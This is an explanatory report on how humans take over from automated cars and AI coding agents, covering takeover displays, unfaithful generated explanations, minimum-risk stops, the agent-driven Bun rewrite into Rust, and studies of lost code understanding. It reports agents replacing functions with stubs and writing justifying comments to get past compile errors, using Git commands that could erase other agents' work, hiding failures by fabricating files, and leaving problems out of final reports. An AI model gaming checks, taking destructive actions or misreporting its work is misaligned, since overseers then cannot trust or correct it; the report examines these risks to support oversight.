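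People remembered some of what the display showed them. When it gave the reason for the takeover but not the speed limit, 2 of 25 people knew the limit afterwards, compared with 16 of 25 for one design that also showed the limit. This suggests that designers should show the few facts a driver needs for the next manoeuvre, which may not include the reason for the takeover.

An uncertainty display continuously shows how well the car is coping, so the driver doesn't need to read a long message. One design in Colley and colleagues' literature review indicated problems such as fog or doubt about which lane the vehicle ahead was in. In a simulator experiment on a snowy road, drivers who could see the car's rating of its own ability trusted it less and looked at the road less, but they took over faster when necessary. Because the experiment measured takeover performance, it provides better evidence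 than ratings of trust. The display gives drivers a reason to look up before they have to act, but only if the rating falls before the car fails. It may not fall in time if a learned model is overconfident.

Drivers have more time for an explanation after a takeover. In another simulator experiment, 40 people each experienced three takeovers, and half of them received explanations afterwards. The explanations made no overall difference to trust or acceptance, and the reported results don't include how well anyone drove. People who received explanations did feel more strongly that they understood the system. This feeling is weak evidence of a better mental model, as the experiments on explanations for AI advice also suggest. A better test would be to explain several takeovers to half of the drivers, then introduce a failure without a warning and see whether that half noticed it sooner.

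### When one network does all the driving

Engineers have usually divided driving software into modules. One module finds objects and lane markings, another predicts how the objects will move, and others plan a path and control the steering and brakes. An end-to-end network replaces most of these modules. It learns from recorded driving to turn camera images into a steering command or a path, without engineers specifying the steps in between.

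With separate modules, engineers can add checks on each module's output. If the first module finds no lane markings, a simple rule can trigger a takeover request that includes the reason. Another rule can respond when camera and radar data conflict about an obstacle. An end-to-end network produces a steering command for every image, including images unlike any in its training data, and may produce no intermediate result that a rule could check. Investigators also lose a record like the Tempe car's log of detected objects.

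However, a modular system doesn't always give a useful warning, and the operator in Tempe didn't get one. The module that detects objects is often a neural network that nobody can read, so the choice is often between one opaque network and several smaller ones with readable signals between them.

Designers can restore some of the lost checks. They can train the network to output the objects and lanes it detects along with its steering commands, or add an independent emergency brake that uses radar. A blocked camera or the end of the mapped area can trigger a takeover request in either kind of car. The hardest failures to catch are those in which every sensor works but the network chooses a bad path with high confidence.

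Some newer systems also generate written reasons for their driving. Nvidia's Alpamayo model, released in late 2025, writes out its reasoning along with the path it plans. A driver can easily understand "slowing for the cyclist", but the cyclist may not be why the car slowed. A network can learn from the same recordings to slow down in the right places and to write what a sensible driver would say there, without the text affecting how it drives.

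Engineers can test this by removing the cyclist from the images and running the system again. If the car slows just as much and the text now gives a different reason, the first explanation was probably wrong or incomplete. Engineers could also replace the text partway through and see whether the planned path changes. If the path never changes, the text isn't guiding the car.

An explanation that passes these tests can still be useless in a silent failure. If the network has missed a cyclist, the explanation won't mention the cyclist and may describe the road as clear. A driver who relies on a fluent commentary might then check the road less often than one who hears nothing. The experiments on spoken explanations don't test this risk. Wiehr and colleagues, for example, wrote theirs in advance for four fixed scenarios, so they were always correct. Their participants' opinions are a poor guide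 to how drivers would handle explanations that are sometimes false.

Written reasons are probably more useful to engineers than to a driver with seven seconds to act. Engineers can search recorded drives for places where the text doesn't match the path, look for conditions that cause these mismatches, and warn drivers about those conditions before they set out. A monitor could also request a takeover whenever it detects a mismatch, but it would miss cases where the text and the path are wrong in the same way.

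### Cars that stop by themselves

Liang's work on time budgets deals with situations the car can predict, such as the end of a motorway. She leaves out sudden hazards, such as a vehicle ahead braking hard, because they need an automated response. One such response is a minimum-risk manoeuvre, in which the car stops in the safest place it can reach, such as the hard shoulder, or its own lane with the hazard lights on. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires the car to start such a manoeuvre if the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request.

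Given the earlier arithmetic, stopping looks attractive. Even with moderate braking, at 4 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 100 km/h stops in 96 metres. A car that can warn its driver of an obstacle 194 metres away could therefore stop by itself in about half that distance, and nobody would have to understand the network to avoid the crash. The driver would only have to get the car past the obstacle, and could take a minute to look around first.

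Stopping is not always safe, though. A stationary car in the fast lane of a motorway or on a level crossing is itself a hazard.

The car also has to detect that it should stop, which it doesn't do in a silent failure, and it has to assess its surroundings correctly while stopping. In October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco. The taxi hit her and stopped, but it misidentified the type of crash. It then tried to pull over, which is a sensible response to many problems, and dragged her about 20 feet.

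When a car stops itself, people outside it do much of the remaining work. Robotaxi companies employ remote staff to answer queries from the car's software or suggest a way past an obstruction, and send crews to collect cars that can't continue. Remote staff usually have more time than a driver at 100 km/h, but they depend on what the cameras show and can't hear or feel the road as a driver can.

Remote staff can also receive many requests at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many confirmation requests at dark traffic lights that responses were delayed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. When a car is stationary, remote staff have time to read why it stopped, so a short, accurate explanation could help them more than it would help a driver with seven seconds to take over.

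## Taking over work from AI agents

An AI agent uses a language model to plan a task and carry it out step by step with tools, for example by editing files, running commands or sending emails. If it fails, the operator often has hours or days to take over, while a driver taking over from an automated car has seconds. But the agent may have worked for days without anyone following each step, so the operator first has to find out what it did.

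Model opacity might matter less when an engineer takes over from a coding agent than when a driver takes over from an automated car. Nobody can read the agent's model, but the code it writes is an ordinary program with written rules, and an engineer can inspect every line. However, agents can write far more code than anyone has time to read.

### What the operator has to reconstruct

Suppose a company asks an agent to move 100,000 customer records to a new database and to email every customer whose address looks out of date. After three hours, the agent stops with an error. An engineer who takes over might find the following:

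| What the engineer needs to know | What the engineer finds | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| What the goal was, and how the agent interpreted it | The agent treated every address older than two years as out of date | The instructions and the agent's plan |
| Which steps it took | It copied 20,000 records, hit an error, started again and copied 60,000 | The log of commands |
| What state things are in now | 20,000 records appear twice, and new orders are still going to the old database | The databases themselves |
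| What can be undone | The engineer can delete the duplicates but can't recall 3,000 emails | The backups and the email system |

The log is an incomplete record of the present state because customers have kept ordering since the agent stopped. The engineer can delete the duplicates without knowing why the model started copying again. The reason would matter more for guessing where else the agent made the same kind of mistake.

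Software can already contain faults from earlier jobs when an engineer takes over. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) examined agents that build on their own earlier changes. When all earlier tests also had to pass, the disadvantage grew to 14 points, mostly because of tests that were already failing when the next task began. The engineer should therefore run all the tests before changing anything. Otherwise, like Bainbridge's plant operator, they could be unable to tell the original fault from the effects of their own adjustments.

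### A million lines in 11 days

A recent software project shows how large this job can become. Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs outside a browser, with over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in the programming language Zig and kept having to fix memory errors. In May 2026 he used AI agents to translate it into Rust, whose compiler rejects many such errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he supervised the work. He is not a neutral source, since he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun and made the model he used.

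The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Up to 64 agents worked at once, and at their peak they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. After 11 days, Sumner merged a change that added 1,009,272 lines. To read those lines as fast as the agents produced them, someone would have had to keep up this pace day and night:

1,009,272 lines / (11 × 24 hours) = 3,823 lines an hour

That is more than one line a second. At an assumed 500 lines an hour, a careful reader would need 2,019 hours, or about a year of full-time work, to read the change once. Even at 2,000 lines an hour, it would take three months.

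Sumner read a lot of the code next to the original, but he relied mainly on controlling how the agents worked. He first spent about three hours with an agent drawing up rules for the translation, then tried them on three of the 1,448 files. After one agent wrote a piece of code, two others looked for bugs in it. These reviewers saw only the change, not the first agent's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the change was wrong.

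When the agents went wrong, Sumner usually changed their instructions and let them continue, so this was a partial takeover at most. Two minutes into the main run, agents that shared a folder began using commands that could hide or erase each other's unsaved work, and he banned those commands. Later, when he wanted every part of the program to compile, the agents got past some errors by replacing functions with stubs, which don't do the real work. They also added long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours.

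An engineer who didn't know what those functions were for might have mistaken the falling error count for progress. Sumner had written the first version of Bun himself, and the translation followed the old code closely, so his understanding of the old program largely applied to the new one. Someone who takes over a program that an agent designed from scratch doesn't have this advantage.

### How much reading the tests replaced

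Bun's tests run more than a million individual checks. They are written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could check both versions. Sumner merged the new version only when every test passed on every platform, with none skipped or deleted. When a test compares a function's output with the correct result, the engineer can learn that the function works in that case without reading its code.

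The port still introduced 19 known regressions (faults in things that used to work). Sumner reports that his team has fixed them all. In one, an agent had set the size of a block of memory to 64 as a placeholder, where the old code used 2,048. This reduced the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects reached the new limit. The tests had passed, but a comment beside the number described it as temporary, so a person reading that line could have spotted the problem.

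Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, thinks Sumner relied too much on the tests. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why anyone should trust tests to catch the bugs in a million unreviewed lines when they had missed so many in the old code. He is also a party to the dispute, and "unreviewed" is too strong, since the agents reviewed every line and Sumner read many of them. But his argument is partly right. Tests that missed an old bug can still show that the translation preserved the behaviour they cover, and Rust's compiler finds many memory errors without them. However, neither the tests nor the compiler protects against a new fault that isn't a memory error and that no test covers, such as the placeholder.

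The port has at least held up in use. Anthropic has shipped it in its coding tool, Claude Code, since June, and Willison (2026) confirmed this independently by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside the installed program. Other projects may not do as well. Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, says that repeating the feat would take a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust set of tests and a willingness to spend a lot on AI. (Bun's port would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.)

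### Do agents erode their overseers' abilities?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that working with agents erodes the skills an engineer like Sumner needs to take over. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". They apply Bainbridge's argument about skill loss to people who approve an agent's work all day, and who therefore stop practising the skills they need to judge it. They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim. Training could then favour confident summaries that make careful review even less likely. They offer no measurements of this loop.

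They claim that people don't understand the particular work an agent has done for them, and that people gradually lose the general ability to do or judge such work. The two claims need different evidence.

Some of their evidence comes from *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), which reports interviews with 17 developers. Samir Passi co-wrote both papers. The developers often treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done. If the plan looked right and the tests passed, they might not read the code closely. One developer found that even a small change, such as to a font size, took a long time because they hadn't written the code. Another had shipped a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier.

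These interviews support the first claim but can't establish the second, because the researchers spoke to each developer once and didn't measure anyone's skill. Twelve of the 17 also worked at the researchers' company, Microsoft, and most gave their agents small tasks. The interviews date from July and August 2025, and people now give agents much longer jobs.

*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that developers concentrate their supervision on planning, before the agent writes any code. They may therefore know the plan well without knowing much about the program. This makes it risky to trust the plan, because if the agent departs from it, the developers' mental model won't match the actual code.

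Mitchell and colleagues also cite a brain-activity experiment on essay writing, in which people using ChatGPT showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions. In the last session, former ChatGPT users wrote without it and remained less engaged, but only 18 of the 54 participants took part in that session. Lower brain activity during a task may only mean that the person is doing less of the work, and writing an essay is quite different from supervising an agent.

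Other studies describe more careful developers. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) observed 13 experienced developers and surveyed 99. These developers planned the work, actively supervised agents and gave them only a few tasks at a time, though they didn't always read the code. In the survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of developers said they watch an agent's output and step in when necessary. But someone can watch an agent closely and still not understand the program it is building. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), 12 of 21 experienced users worried that they were losing their understanding of their code.

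### Experiments on understanding and repairing the result

Researchers have begun to measure this loss of understanding, which many engineers call cognitive debt. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, had 35 students, academics and professional developers write one short piece of code alone and another with an AI chatbot. For a third task, participants only read the description. The researchers then planted errors in each participant's two programs and in a finished solution to the third task, and asked participants to find them:

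| Code that participants checked | Errors found | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Code they had written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Code they had written with AI | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Code they had never seen | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

People were worse at checking code they had written with AI than code they had written alone, but much better than at checking unfamiliar code. Using AI also seems worthwhile here, because it saved about ten minutes of programming and added half a minute of checking, though people missed more errors.

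The trade-off may be worse for larger jobs. Participants checked their code in the same session, and they said that remembering the original helped them find 59% of the errors they caught in their own code, compared with 34% in the AI-assisted code. This advantage from memory would probably fade over weeks. They had also guided the chatbot themselves through a task of about 15 minutes. An operator who takes over after an agent has worked alone for days is closer to the people in the last row of the table, who knew the goal but still missed a third of the errors.

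Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested what happens when people have to continue the work. They asked 54 students to build a web version of a game similar to noughts and crosses. Some students had an agent that edited their files directly, which resembles ordinary agent use. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students did not know they would later be asked questions about the code.

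Students who used the agent built better games but understood their code much less well, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. They then had to add features, such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help. They did slightly better than the other students, but they had started from better code. They did worse once the researchers adjusted for this, so using an agent can produce a good program but leave the user less able to change it.

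With the agent, beginners also produced code as accurate as that of stronger programmers, though they understood less of it. A manager who looks only at finished work therefore can't tell who could take over from the agent. The experiment compared two kinds of AI help, so it doesn't show how people using either kind would compare with people who had no AI.

AI assistance doesn't always harm understanding. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and Haque (2025) found that the coding assistant GitHub Copilot helped people work on existing code without significantly changing how well they understood it. After writing, those who understood the code better went back to look at it 4.7 times as often as those who understood it less. Checking may improve understanding, or people who understand the code may know what to check.

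Together, these experiments support Mitchell and colleagues' first claim, that people understand less of a piece of work when AI does more of it. They provide little evidence about gradual loss of ability, because each tested people over a short period. The closest evidence comes from an experiment with 52 developers, summarised by Oertel and colleagues, in which people who used AI while learning an unfamiliar code library scored lower on a quiz about it. This shows that they learned less, not that they lost an existing skill.

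Losing programming skill would matter, though, because better programmers found errors faster in Oertel and colleagues' experiment and understood their code better in Balepur and colleagues' experiment. To find out whether using agents weakens this skill, researchers could randomly assign developers to work with or without agents for several months, then ask them all to repair the same broken program without help.

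### Why a complete log may not be enough

An operator could try to make up for poor understanding by reading the agent's log, which may record every command and all the text the model wrote. The first obstacle is that the log may be too long to read. Bun's agents generated 690 million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models produce. If a token averages three-quarters of a word and a person reads 250 words a minute, reading them all would take 34,500 hours, or about 17 years of full-time work.

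Engineers are unlikely to read a log from beginning to end, but one who knows that a file is missing can search for its name and, within seconds, find the command that deleted it. A search needs a symptom to start from, though, and a silent failure may not have one. Reading along while the agent works is no easier. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, point out that AI systems used in security monitoring already produce written reasoning faster than anyone can read it. They propose showing a busy operator only the riskiest steps, but they haven't tested this.

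The log also mixes records with the model's own claims. Ordinary software records which command ran and what it returned, and these records are usually reliable. The model writes the plan, the reasons for each step and the final report. Its stated reasons, like explanations produced after the fact, may not match what caused the behaviour. Conklin and colleagues cite several studies that found such mismatches were frequent, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid their failures, for example by fabricating files.

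Suppose the log shows that an agent deleted a database table and gave the reason "this table is no longer in use". The engineer can check whether anything was using the table, but can't check directly whether the stated reason was why the agent deleted it. The engineer can restore the table without knowing this, but model opacity does make the takeover harder if the engineer wants to predict which other tables the agent would delete.

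Written reasoning can still provide leads. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) tested coding agents whose instruction file described an outdated folder layout. In one case, agents running a small Claude model often noted the mismatch while working, but only one final report mentioned it. None of the agents suggested correcting the file, so the next agent would have met the same obstacle. Their task was only to fix a bug, so leaving the file unchanged wasn't disobedience. But an operator who read only the final reports would have missed a problem recorded in the working notes.

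### Pausing, undoing and asking another AI

An operator can often stop work on a computer safely, unlike a moving car. During Bun's 11-day translation, users still had the old version, so Sumner could have stopped at any time without affecting them. Stopping is less safe when an agent is working on a live system. In the invented database example, stopping halfway leaves customers split between two databases while orders keep arriving.

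Version control software keeps earlier versions of a program, so an engineer can also restore the last working one without finding out what the agent did afterwards. This is another exception to premise 1. Starting again often takes little effort too. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that correcting an agent partway through didn't get it back on track, so the developer stopped it, improved the instructions and restarted it.

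Restoring an old version requires knowing which version was good. If a failure goes unnoticed for two weeks, colleagues may have built on the faulty code, and going back would also remove their work. An agent can also damage the means of recovery. The commands that Bun's agents misused were part of Git, the version control software. Sumner addressed that with instructions, but he wanted a stronger safeguard for tests that could overload the computer, so he had the operating system limit memory and processing power. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times. The equivalent precaution for backups is to keep them where the agent can't reach them.

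Another AI could do much of the reading. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) describes an experiment in which programmers correctly answered 90.2% of questions about newly generated code when a tool placed short AI explanations beside it, compared with 65.0% for those using a chatbot. But in Balepur and colleagues' experiment, the agent also summarised its work and displayed its changes for review, and its users still understood less than the people who wrote their own code.

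Asking an AI for specific faults is safer than asking for a general summary. One of Bun's reviewing agents pointed to a place where the program would free the same memory twice, which an engineer can check by reading a few lines of code. If a summary omits an important change, the reader doesn't know where to look for it. Agreement between agents is weak evidence if they tend to miss the same faults. The agents that wrote and reviewed Bun's code were all Claude, and they missed the 19 regressions.

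None of this helps after an agent has sent an email, made a payment, published a password or deleted the only copy of a file. The operator has to prevent such actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 65% of developers wanted agents to check in before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code. But people who get too many requests stop reading them. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and each request takes 30 seconds, the operator spends 100 minutes a day on approvals. If only five of those actions are irreversible and the agent asks only about them, the operator could spend 20 minutes on each in the same time.

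Ordinary rule-based software can hold back every payment or deletion, even if the agent's model is opaque. Cases that depend on context are harder, since the same command might delete a temporary file or the only copy of a contract. Designers can make some of these actions reversible by moving deleted files to a store that the agent can't empty, or by delaying emails for an hour so that an operator who notices a mistake can cancel them.
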